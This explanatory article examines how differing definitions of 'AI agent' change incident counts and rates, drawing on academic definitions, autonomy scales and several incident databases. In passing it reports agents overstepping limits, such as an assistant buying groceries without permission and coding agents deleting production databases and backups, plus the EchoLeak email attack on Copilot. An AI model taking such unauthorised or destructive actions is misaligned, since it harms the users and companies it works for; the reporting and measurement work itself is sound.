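# How the definition of "AI agent" changes incident and deployment statistics

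## What counts as an AI agent

An AI agent is, loosely, an AI system that takes actions toward a goal with some independence. The term usually excludes software that only answers questions in text and includes software that books flights, edits files or sends messages. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about the many products in between. Computer scientists have used the word "agent" in conflicting ways since the 1970s, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) still found no widely accepted definition.

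This disagreement affects published statistics. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of publicly disclosed agent failures, includes 44 records about autonomous machines that act in the physical world without generative AI, the kind of model that produces text, images or code. In 43 of them the harm was realized, meaning that a real party suffered it, rather than a researcher showing that it was possible. The registry's main analysis covers only generative systems, so it excludes all 44 records. Counting these machines as agents would add 43 cases of realized harm to the total.

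*Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that the definitions of "AI agent" regulators have published so far are not legally binding and conflict with each other. The EU data protection supervisor's definition requires several agents working together, while New Zealand's requires only one.

### Anything that perceives and acts

The oldest definition still in wide use comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Under its definition, an agent is anything we can regard as sensing its environment and changing it through effectors, the parts or commands with which it acts. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out that this definition includes every computer program if the environment is whatever supplies input and takes output, because receiving input then counts as sensing and producing output counts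 as acting.

Russell and Norvig offered the notion of an agent as an aid to analysis and denied that it "divides the world into agents and non-agents." That is reasonable for a textbook, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a record belongs in a database.

Franklin and Graesser tried to repair the definition by adding conditions. Their autonomous agent senses and acts over a period of time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in ways that affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify because the checks it prints do not normally change the data it reads next, and after one run it sits idle until someone calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects words while the writer types might qualify. A thermostat meets every condition, including the last, because switching on the heating changes the temperature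 it measures a few minutes later. Franklin and Graesser accepted that thermostats qualify, but admitted that their class was probably too large to be useful as it stood and advised others to add requirements to suit their purpose.

A dataset built on so wide a definition would not need a new definition each time the technology changed. The 1995 wording covers robotaxis and language models equally well, but it also excludes almost nothing.

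Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, asked for more. They were already worried that "agent" might turn into a "noise" term, and they separated two uses of it. Their weak notion has four parts:

- autonomy, or running without direct human intervention and with some control over one's own actions and internal state;
- social ability, or exchanging messages with other agents and possibly with people;
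- reactivity, or responding in good time to changes in the environment;
- pro-activeness, or taking the initiative toward a goal instead of only responding.

The strong notion adds that designers describe or build the system in terms of mental states such as knowledge, belief and intention. This is a poor filter because even a simple device can be described that way. Wooldridge and Jennings cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which can be coherently described as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes someone wants it to. The description is pointless because a simpler mechanical account is available, but it would be hard to judge whether such a description is pointless for each of ten thousand incident reports.

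The weak notion is more usable, mostly because of pro-activeness, which separates software that initiates actions from software that waits for a prompt. But Wooldridge, who co-wrote that definition, later required less of a plain agent. His book chapter *Intelligent Agents* requires only that it act autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives. A thermostat qualifies, and so does xbiff, a small Unix program that checks for new mail and changes an icon on the screen. The chapter requires reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability only of an *intelligent* agent. Anyone who cites Wooldridge's definition therefore has to specify which one, because a mail checker counts as an agent under only one of them.

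### Agency by degrees

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. It names four characteristics that raise a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if built to pursue a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time.

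Chan and colleagues illustrate agency with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the notes. A more agentic system is given only the topic and does the searching and selecting itself. They also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long stretches without an operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues consider them autonomous but without agency.

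A sliding scale makes sense for anticipating harm, which was the paper's purpose, because risk probably grows gradually as these characteristics accumulate. But counting agents requires a cutoff, which the scale doesn't provide. Two careful people could score the same system identically on all four characteristics and still disagree on whether to include it in the count.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, come closer to a definition that can be used for counting. They compared seven definitions from computer science and identified four properties, each scored from 0 to 5. Autonomy (A) is the capacity to act without outside direction. At A.1 the system performs a single automated task, at A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at A.5 nobody oversees it. Goal complexity (GC) rises from one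 simple goal to many subgoals that the system must balance and prioritize, and at the highest level to goals it generates itself. Generality (G) rises from a single specialty, such as one game, to the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score efficacy (E), the power to change the environment, by combining two ratings in a grid. They rate how much the system can alter its surroundings and whether those surroundings are simulated, mediated (people carry out or interpret what the system produces) or physical. Small effects in the physical world score E.3, the same as moderate effects through human intermediaries. A system that can only observe scores 0 in all three environments.

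They then scored four real systems. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, got A.3, E.1, GC.2 and G.1. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools, got A.2, E.2, GC.3 and G.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that could operate a browser and other software, got A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3. A Waymo robotaxi got A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2.

How many of these four systems count as agents depends on the cutoff applied to their scores. If an agent must have at least intermediate autonomy (A.3), three qualify and ChatGPT-3.5 does not. If it must instead work across several task domains (G.3), two qualify, including ChatGPT-3.5 but not the robotaxi. If it must meet both requirements, only Claude qualifies.

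*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of deployed products, had to set cutoffs of this kind. For instance, it counted a product's goals as complex enough if the product could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. A tool call is one request by a model to run code, query a service, change a file or otherwise act through software. The theory doesn't single out three, but an index needs some cutoff to decide which products to include.

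Scores also go out of date quickly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a profile describes a system in a particular configuration, and that the same underlying model can score very differently once a developer connects it to new tools. A product update can therefore turn a chatbot into an agent without a new name or a new entry in anyone's records.

### A model with tools

People who build software on language models mostly use a shorter definition. The programmer Simon Willison, in *19 posts tagged "agent-definitions"*, has collected dozens of definitions and settled on a language model that calls tools in a loop to achieve a goal. At a developer conference in May 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defined agents as "models using tools in a loop." The important part is the loop, in which the model calls a tool, receives the result as new input, and uses it to choose the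 next call, until the task is done or something stops it.

According to Willison (2024), *Building effective agents*, by Anthropic engineers Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, calls a system a workflow when a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in advance, even if a language model performs every one of them. It reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools, and uses "agentic systems" to cover both. Two companies with identical office software could therefore report very different totals if one counted its agentic systems and the other counted only its agents.

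This definition is easier to check than the older ones because tool calls leave traces in logs, which an outsider with access can inspect. It excludes every system not built on a language model. It also doesn't distinguish systems by what is at stake, so a program that looks up the weather in a loop qualifies just as one that moves money does.

OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf." This does not specify how much independence is enough, and a demanding reader can require a great deal. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that the "year of agents" would take a decade. Karpathy had in mind something like an employee or intern who could keep learning on the job. Willison, who had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents, noticed that he and Karpathy did not disagree about the software. Both claims could be true of the same products,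 because coding tools that run in a loop had arrived but replacements for interns had not.

*Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared how leading technology and consulting firms define AI agents on seven features: autonomy, reliance on a large language model, learning from feedback, memory, planning, collaboration, and perception of the environment. Only autonomy appeared in every definition. The firms differed in how much they emphasized the other six, or did not mention them.

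Even autonomy, the feature these definitions share, is loosely defined. IBM and Amazon's cloud division both describe a spectrum of autonomy that begins with simple reactive agents following strict rules, much like a thermostat. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots. The consultancy McKinsey seems to include them, telling readers who have used a customer service chatbot or had a model write a sonnet that they already know "a rudimentary version of AI agents." McKinsey also surveys companies on their use of agents, so it matters what its respondents take the word to mean.

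CSIS worries mostly about military procurement. A buyer who asks for "agentic capabilities" may get little more than a chatbot or a system with more autonomy than anyone realized, and the vendor will have met the specification either way. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) similarly worries that public policy may be based on obsolete or incomplete definitions. Lassiter and Bent organize their survey of evaluation methods around five dimensions of "agenticness" taken from earlier work: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behavior, and coherence over time. Neither of the two graded schemes above includes learning, so the researchers who grade agency also disagree about what it includes.

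### How much the user still does

Autonomy is the one feature everybody names, so a finer measure of it would be useful. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user. The paper illustrates every grade with the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keeps the model, its tools and its computer constant.

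At level 1, the user is an *operator* who plans and directs the work, while the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report when asked. At level 2, the user is a *collaborator* who edits the agent's draft plan, divides the tasks with the agent, and can take over any task at any time. At level 3, the user is a *consultant* who gives preferences and expertise and can pause the agent or request changes, but no longer takes over tasks. At level 4, the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it meets a problem it cannot resolve, such as a login page or a consequential action that needs approval. At level 5, the user is an *observer* with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

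Only the user's role changes in the example, so Feng and colleagues can treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. They also separate it from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may have high autonomy if it runs all day in the background. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask has more agency and less autonomy. Because a level belongs to a deployment, the same product may be at level 2 in one office and level 4 in another, so statistics based on a list of products have no single correct level to record for each one.

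The levels are also harder to assign than they seem, because systems with the same confirmation step can belong at different levels. An email assistant that asks before it sends is at level 1, with the user as operator, if it drafts a reply only when the user requests one. It is at level 4, with the user as approver, if it sorts the inbox, chooses which messages need an answer, writes all the replies and stops only for a final click. On Chan's scale, the confirmation step lowers the score in both cases, because a human must approve each email before it has any effect.

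Feng and colleagues propose a test to settle such cases. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the required success rate, it is at level 5. If not, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. The procedure is concrete, but it is in tension with their thesis. An agent may need help because its developer made it ask or because it is not very good, and the test assigns the same level in either case.

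### Six systems under five definitions

The table applies the definitions to six familiar kinds of system. The rows for the chatbot, the tool-using model and the robotaxi use Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scores. The remaining cells follow from the wording of each definition, and some could reasonably be classified differently.

| System | Textbook: perceives and acts | Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Model using tools in a loop |
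|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No: takes no initiative and has no social ability | Low: direct effect, but every step specified | GC.1, G.1, yet E.3 | No |
| Plain chatbot | Yes, if text counts as sensing and acting | No: waits for a prompt | Low to middling: people act on its output | A.2, E.2, GC.3, G.3 | No: has no tools |
| Email assistant that asks before sending | Yes | Arguable: depends on how much it starts by itself | Middling: a person stands before the effect | About A.3, E.2 | Yes |
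| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | High | About A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.3 | Yes |
| Robotaxi | Yes | Yes, if contact with riders and remote staff is social ability | High on directness, narrower in task | A.4, E.4, GC.4, G.2 | No, unless a language model drives |
| Fixed-rule workflow | Yes, on a loose reading | No: takes no initiative | Low: close to the factory robot | Low, but still on the scale | No: the programmer chose the steps |

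Six systems in the table qualify as agents under the textbook definition. Two qualify under the weak notion, or three with the email assistant. Two also qualify under the tools-in-a-loop definition, which includes the email assistant but excludes the robotaxi. Only the coding agent clearly qualifies or ranks near the top under every definition, which may be why discussions of agents rely on it so heavily. Someone who tests a new definition only on coding agents will find that it agrees with all the others.

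The thermostat's E.3 is correct under the efficacy grid, which assigns a 3 to any small effect in the physical world. A device that switches a boiler therefore scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5, even though ChatGPT-3.5's words have reached millions of people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the grid is a rough heuristic whose weights may need adjusting. A registry that used efficacy alone as its entry test would include many household appliances.

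Whether to count the robotaxi matters more. It has the highest autonomy and efficacy scores of the four rated systems and operates among people who never agreed to use it, yet the definition most popular with software developers excludes it. A decent argument for excluding it is that driving systems have their own regulators and crash data, and an average that mixed cars with coding tools would describe neither. But anyone who excludes driving systems should state next to the total that it omits a kind of machine whose failures cause physical injury.

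### The parts of a rate

Counting agents isn't enough, because we also have to relate what goes wrong to how much the agents do. A rate divides the number of events counted (the numerator) by a total (the denominator). The denominator should measure exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, such as systems in service, sessions, tool calls or miles. The numerator and denominator each have a unit of counting, which is what a single entry stands for.

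Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI systems for a year: 600 chatbots, 300 email assistants that ask before sending, and 100 coding agents that act without asking. Over the year, the chatbots have 6 incidents, the email assistants 6, and the coding agents 8. The company's incident rate for agents depends on which of these systems count as agents.

| What the company calls an agent | Agents | Incidents | Incidents per 100 agents |
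|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Email assistants and coding agents | 400 | 14 | 3.5 |
| Coding agents only | 100 | 8 | 8 |

All three answers are correct, but they answer different questions. A reader can use any of them if they know the definition behind it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) states this principle in a heading, "the denominator defines the question," and argues that exposure is part of what is being measured, not just a correction to apply afterward.

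Measuring incidents per task instead of per system can reverse a comparison. Suppose 100 coding agents each complete 1,000 tasks in a year and have 8 incidents in total, while 300 email assistants each complete 100 tasks and have 6. The coding agents have four times as many incidents per system, at 8 per 100 against 2. But the email assistants have two and a half times as many per task, at 2 per 10,000 against 0.8. An insurer who covers each installation needs the per-system rate, while a manager deciding where to send the next task needs the per-task rate.

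Incident totals also depend on the unit of counting. If one coding agent deletes the files of fifty customers, that could count as one incident or fifty. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives a coordinated malware campaign a single record however many victims it has. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) drew on the AI Incident Database, which collects cases submitted by the public, when it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them. Counting reports as incidents there would make the total more than four times as large. The same problem affects counts of agents, which serve as denominators for incident rates. Anthropic built a research tool in which a lead agent starts others to search in parallel, and early versions sometimes started 50 of them for a simple query. There is no natural way to decide whether that was one agent or 51. In May 2026, the software executive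 Boris Mann called "11 AI agents" a meaningless phrase, about as informative as saying that someone has 11 spreadsheets.

Many publications report only raw incident counts because good denominators are scarce. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists three things that a raw count combines: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often each use does harm. A rising count may reflect an increase in any of them. The framework adopts a method from epidemiology, in which investigators first set a standard case definition and then estimate exposure separately from the rate of harm. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses a respectable proxy for exposure, the autonomous miles that companies report to California's motor vehicle department. For deepfakes, it uses the stars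 that programmers give to relevant projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which is a weaker proxy because a star is a bookmark and may not correspond to any fake video.

The worst errors come when the numerator and denominator use different definitions of agent. In the example of the invented company, a journalist takes all 20 incidents from a database that labels any AI product an agent, then divides by the 100 agents in an industry list that admits only coding agents. This gives 20 incidents per 100 agents, two and a half times the highest of the three consistent rates. A trade association instead takes the 8 incidents that meet the strict definition and divides by the 1,000 "agents" that managers reported in a survey. This gives 0.8 incidents per 100 agents, well below the lowest consistent rate. The two published rates differ by a factor of 25, and neither describes an actual set of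 systems, even though every number used to calculate them is accurate.

This mistake is easy to make with real data because the numerator and denominator seldom come from the same source. Incident databases supply the numerators, while company surveys, product lists and developers' logs supply the denominators, and each has its own criteria for what to include. The mismatch can also develop over time. If the database that covers the company used to accept only coding agents and this year begins to accept email assistants as well, while the industry list stays the same, the rate rises 75 percent, from 8 per hundred to 14, even though no system's behavior has changed. Statisticians call the point where the criteria change a series break, and readers will mistake it for a trend unless the publisher marks it.

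## How general incident databases record agents

Anyone counting agent incidents to calculate a rate is likely to start with one of four public collections that cover AI in general: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AIAAIC Repository or the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Their definitions of an incident differ, and none has a required field for whether an agent acted. A count of agent incidents from any of them therefore depends heavily on how someone worded a title, tag or summary.

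### What each collection admits

The AIID's editors group the public's reports of the same event into one numbered incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) quotes the database's current definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. This definition is broad, since it includes unproven harms and near misses. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes two other categories in the database. An "issue" is an anticipated harm that has not happened, and a "variant" is a similar event involving the same systems.

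The OECD defines "incident" more strictly. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is a hazard. The OECD's monitor collects both, so it includes near misses as hazards.

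Software builds the monitor's events from news articles. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, each event takes the most common label among its articles. If an event starts as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard. If no article describes either, it becomes "unrelated." The label therefore depends partly on press coverage, and two follow-up stories about future risks could cause an event that did real harm to be recorded as a hazard.

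AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and its curators select cases by hand. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm," so it too counts near misses. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that AIAAIC held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024.

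The MIT tracker uses a language model to sort incidents into categories based on the AIID's reports. It has no entry criteria of its own, so it includes whatever incidents the AIID's editors accepted. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports that 1,600 incidents have been classified.

The OECD monitor counts some reports, research and warnings as events, alongside failures of particular systems. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025) covers a report from the security company SailPoint, in which 80 percent of companies using AI agents said the agents had behaved unexpectedly. OECD's *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* (2026) covers academic research on what could go wrong when agents interact. A third entry records a warning from the UN's human rights chief. All three mention agents or agentic AI, and each counts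 as one event, as does OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), in which a company and its customers lost data.

### No required field for agents

Suppose a coding agent issues a command to delete a customer database and a permission check blocks it. The table shows the label each definition implies for this near miss and the field in each collection that comes closest to recording that an agent acted.

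| Collection | The blocked deletion is | Closest field to "an agent acted" | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An incident | Autonomy level, in an optional taxonomy | Trained annotators, for some incidents |
| OECD monitor | A hazard | None, though the summary may mention an agent | A language model |
| AIAAIC | An incident, if it becomes public | None, though curators record the system involved | Curators |
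| MIT tracker | An incident, if the AIID admits it | Whether a human, an AI or something else was responsible | A language model |

The AIID's autonomy field comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, whose annotators judge how autonomously the system was operating at the time of the incident. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* describe three levels. At level 1, the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight. At level 2, a person watches it and can override it in real time. At level 3, the system makes suggestions and a person chooses whether to go ahead. This order is the reverse of Feng and colleagues' scale, where level 5 is the most autonomous, so anyone who merges data from the two has to reverse one scale.

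A high autonomy rating doesn't make a system an agent. An algorithm that ranks videos with nobody watching is at level 1, while an email assistant that does all the work but waits for the user to click before it sends is at level 3. A researcher who used level 1 as a proxy for "agent" would count the ranking algorithm and miss the assistant.

Most incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) probably have no autonomy rating. Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently and colleagues review the result, which is careful but slow. CSET's chart of incidents by sector totals only 268 entries, though the database had 1,366 incidents by March 2026. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* likewise describes most of the database's reports as having only core metadata and the taxonomies as underused. Sidhu and colleagues found in July 2026 that none of the taxonomies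 covered the full database. AIID staff aren't obliged to complete the classifications, because the database's *List of taxonomies* makes each taxonomy the responsibility of the outside group that contributed it.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* covers every incident it processes, but its categories don't isolate agents. One category records whether a human, an AI or something else was responsible, so a chatbot that gives dangerous advice can be put in the same category as an agent that deletes files. The tracker's national security view is a partial exception, because it rates autonomy alongside novelty and imminence as part of a threat assessment. That rating does not establish what kind of system was involved or whether that system took the harmful step.

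*The Agent Incident Registry* compares the documented fields of all four collections and reaches much the same result. It rates the AIID's coverage of agent mechanisms as partial, because of its optional fields, and the other three as "not explicit." The OECD's 2025 framework for incident reports goes somewhat further, with questions about a system's autonomy and about multiple interacting systems. However, people who file reports answer those questions, whereas the OECD's monitor draws on news coverage.

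### Counting one label in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has tags for kinds of system. Its editors attach "entities" to each incident, such as the developer, the victims and the systems implicated, and each entity has a page listing its incidents. The *Agentic AI system* page listed four incidents on March 25, 2026. The *AI agent systems* page listed at least 73 on November 28, 2026, including those four.

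The editors probably renamed or merged the tag between those dates. Another tag on the March page, "LLM-integrated code assistant," had also become plural by November. Comparing the two pages as a time series would show an eighteenfold increase in eight months, but the totals don't show how much of it came from the tag change.

The database also had near-duplicate tags. In November it listed "OpenAI agents" and "OpenAI AI agents" as separate entities. The page showed an incident about an agent's use of a cryptocurrency wallet under the first, and incidents about a software registry and Canada's national archives under the second. A reader who followed one tag could easily miss incidents filed under the other.

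A title search for the word "agent" gives yet another total. It would find 47 of the 73 incidents and miss 26, more than a third. The missed incidents include the most reported one on the page, a cyber-espionage campaign with 34 reports. Its title refers to the product, Claude Code. Other missed titles use "model," "assistant," "tool" or "bot." A full-text search would recover some of these incidents but could also return stories about human agents, such as immigration officers.

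The tag also doesn't establish that an agent did anything harmful. It marks the agent only as an "implicated system," the database's term for this type of entity. In one of the 73 incidents, an agent at Meta gave advice and employees saw data they should not have seen. In another, an attacker exploited an agent that sorted bug reports. A third concerns a weapons group that used a coding tool to write missile guidance software, and a fourth concerns a layoff process that relied on several AI systems. These cases may well belong in a database of AI harm, but 73 is not the number of times agents caused harm. It combines cases in which agents acted, were attacked or produced output that people used.

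### Old incidents, repeated reports and a popular word

The lowest-numbered incident visible on the November page is number 1028, from February 2025, in which OpenAI's Operator bought groceries without permission. Under the textbook definition, a self-driving car is an agent, and researchers have found enough driving incidents in the AIID to study them as a group, but none of the 73 titles describes a driving incident. The editors may have decided that cars aren't agents, or the tag may not have existed when those incidents came in. The page doesn't give a reason.

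The AIID's incident numbers rise roughly with time, so they show how unevenly the tag is distributed over time. Of the numbers up to 1373, 5 appear on the November page, or about one in 275. Of the 473 numbers from 1374 to 1846, 68 appear, or about one in seven. Some of this increase is surely real, because agents became much more common over the period, but it doesn't measure how much more often agents fail.

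Reporting changed at the same time. Eleven of the 73 titles describe mishaps in which a model reached a real system while a developer or tester was evaluating it. The number of such incidents in the database depends on how many tests companies run and how many failures become public. A laboratory that discloses its mishaps will therefore look worse than one that has more but doesn't disclose them.

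The term "AI agent" also became more popular. A journalist in 2023 might have called a program that trades tokens a bot, while one in 2026 may call the same program an AI agent. An editor who relies on the articles will then tag only the newer incident as involving an agent. To separate this effect from the others, someone would have to apply one definition to the whole database, including incidents from before the term caught on.

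Counts also depend on how editors divide events into incidents. In August 2025 Anthropic published a report on several kinds of misuse, including extortion against at least 17 organizations and fraudulent job applications by North Korean operatives. The AIID recorded it as one incident. In July 2026 the company disclosed three break-ins during security evaluations, which the AIID recorded as three incidents. Each of the three has 16 reports, and many of those may be the same articles, since the disclosures came out on the same day. The report counts for these three incidents and the espionage campaign add up to 82.

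There is no agreed rule for whether to count one incident or many when the same failure recurs, or when one model harms people through many separate deployments. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. It is especially awkward for agents because one faulty update can reach thousands of installations on the same afternoon.

### Several taxonomies or one

The AIID deliberately hosts several taxonomies. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its founders reasoned that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, so the database should not impose one classification. For example, a lawyer may want to classify an incident by the right the system violated, and an engineer by the component that failed.

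MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) provides some evidence that people classify the same incidents differently. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately rated ten incidents, using the same reports and instructions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 on severity of harm and 0.56 on risk level under the EU's AI Act. The sample is small, and neither rating concerned agents. Still, severity seems easier to judge than whether a half-supervised email assistant is an agent.

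Sidhu and colleagues are less concerned about competing taxonomies than about competing definitions. A definition can determine who has a legal duty to report, so conflicting definitions cause friction that someone eventually has to resolve. Taxonomies can coexist because they are used to answer different questions. But Sidhu and colleagues also recognize that analysis across many incidents, which a statistic about agents requires, needs a common taxonomy and reporting system.

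Different taxonomies can coexist well in one database if each covers every incident. Suppose two groups each label all 1,600 incidents, and one counts 80 agent incidents under a strict definition while the other counts 300 under a loose one. A reader can look up the 220 incidents that only the loose definition includes and decide whether they matter. If one group instead labels a few hundred old incidents and the other labels only recent ones, a reader can't tell how much of the difference between the totals comes from the definitions and how much from the choice of incidents. The AIID is closer to the second case, because CSET's annotators have covered only part of the database and the agent tag appears mostly on recent incidents.

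Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other." Revising it would make the categories useful again but would break comparison with earlier years. Language models make it much cheaper to relabel every incident, and MIT plans to do so with a newer model and revised instructions. However, the models don't always give the same labels twice. When MIT ran each one three times on the same incidents, the most consistent model averaged 94 percent self-consistency across the five taxonomies and the least consistent averaged 69 percent. Unless MIT keeps the old labels alongside the new ones, a chart of the same 1,600 incidents could change from one version to the next, and readers would have no way to find out why.

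## One registry of agent incidents, four different shares of real harm

Unlike the four general databases, the Agent Incident Registry has a required field for whether an agent acted. Five researchers at the software company Anaconda froze it for analysis on September 5, 2026, when it held 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. Even with that field, the share of events that did real harm is 24, 32, 33 or 38 percent, depending on which records a reader counts.

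### From 602 candidates to 487 records

The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including the general databases, security advisories, companies' own disclosures, academic papers, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. The same event often appeared in several sources, so they looked for matching identifiers, quotations, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

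To enter the registry, a candidate needs a source the team can retrieve and a verbatim sentence that establishes what happened. Leads that fail this test go into quarantine, according to the Agent Incident Registry's *Submit an incident* page. The quarantine held 52 leads when the researchers froze the data. Thirty records rest on secondhand reporting and are labeled "medium confidence." The rule keeps out rumors, but a quotation proves only that someone made a claim, and the researchers did not reproduce the failures.

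The Agent Incident Registry website describes agents broadly, as systems that "call tools, browse, write code, drive, or act with delegated authority," so the registry includes robotaxis, which the tools-in-a-loop definition leaves out. To be listed, an event must also involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or a user's delegated permissions. This excludes deepfakes, audits of biased output, disputes over training data, and older algorithms that rank people or determine eligibility. It also excludes most jailbreaks, in which someone prompts a chatbot to produce forbidden text, unless a concrete security or safety control failed.

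Other counts of agent incidents have produced very different totals. Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, reported that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database listed 30 incidents since 2022, about a sixteenth of the registry's total for almost the same years. A gap that large must come from which incidents each collection includes and how widely its curators search.

The shares also depend on the rules for splitting events. A software flaw and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about harm.

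### Who acted, and how the event became public

The registry separates realized harm from demonstrated capability, such as a researcher breaking into a live product without hurting anyone. A coding agent's deletion of a production database on the programming platform Replit was realized harm. EchoLeak, a flaw that let a crafted email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, counts as demonstrated capability because nobody documented any loss to a customer, although the paper describing it called it a "real-world" exploit.

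The registry also records, separately from harm, the event's causal role and the route by which it became public. An "in the wild" record describes an attack or attempted attack that someone observed. A safety failure is an event that no adversary triggered. In a responsible disclosure, someone reports a flaw in a shipped product, and in a research demonstration, researchers stage the failure themselves.

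| Field | Category | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role | The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| Causal role | The AI was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| Causal role | A person acted on its output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Causal role | Someone only drew out a response | 2 | 0 |
| Route | In the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Route | Safety failure | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Route | Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) |
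| Route | Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

The route predicts harm far better than the causal role does. Of the 184 records with realized harm, 179 are attacks in the wild or safety failures, and the other five come from the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. This is roughly what one would expect, since researchers who find a flaw usually try not to harm anyone with it, and failures that harm nobody are less likely to reach the news.

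The five exceptions show that the two fields are different. In one research demonstration, code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. In another, researchers found 11,908 working credentials, and the affected companies had to replace or revoke keys. Both count as realized harm, and each has the same weight in the totals as a company losing its production database. The registry has no usable measure of severity, because too few sources report financial losses or whether the damage could be undone.

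The share of real harm is high among records in which a person acted on the output, probably because people seldom report bad advice that everyone ignored.

### Four populations

*The Agent Incident Registry* reports the share with realized harm for four overlapping populations.

| Records counted | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generative system acted | 336 | 81 | 24% |
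| Any record about a generative system | 441 | 140 | 32% |
| Any agent acted, generative or not | 380 | 124 | 33% |
| Everything | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The researchers use the first row for their main analysis. The third row adds the 44 records about physical machines without generative AI. Harm occurred in 43 of them, which raises the share by nine points. The second row adds a different group of 105 records, in which a generative system was attacked, a person acted on its output, or someone only elicited a response. Harm occurred in 59 of these.

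The second and third rows are almost equal by coincidence, because one adds machines that failed in the physical world and the other adds hacked chatbots and bad advice. A reader who saw 32 percent in one article and 33 percent in another would reasonably assume that both measured the same thing.

The 38 percent figure is the easiest to misuse. The Agent Incident Registry website defines realized harm as consequences a real party suffered "because of an AI agent," and 184 records have this label. But the registry's causal-role field shows that the agent didn't act in 60 of them. In 29 the AI was the target, and in 31 a person acted on its output. Saying that agents caused harm in 184 incidents would therefore overstate the number by almost half.

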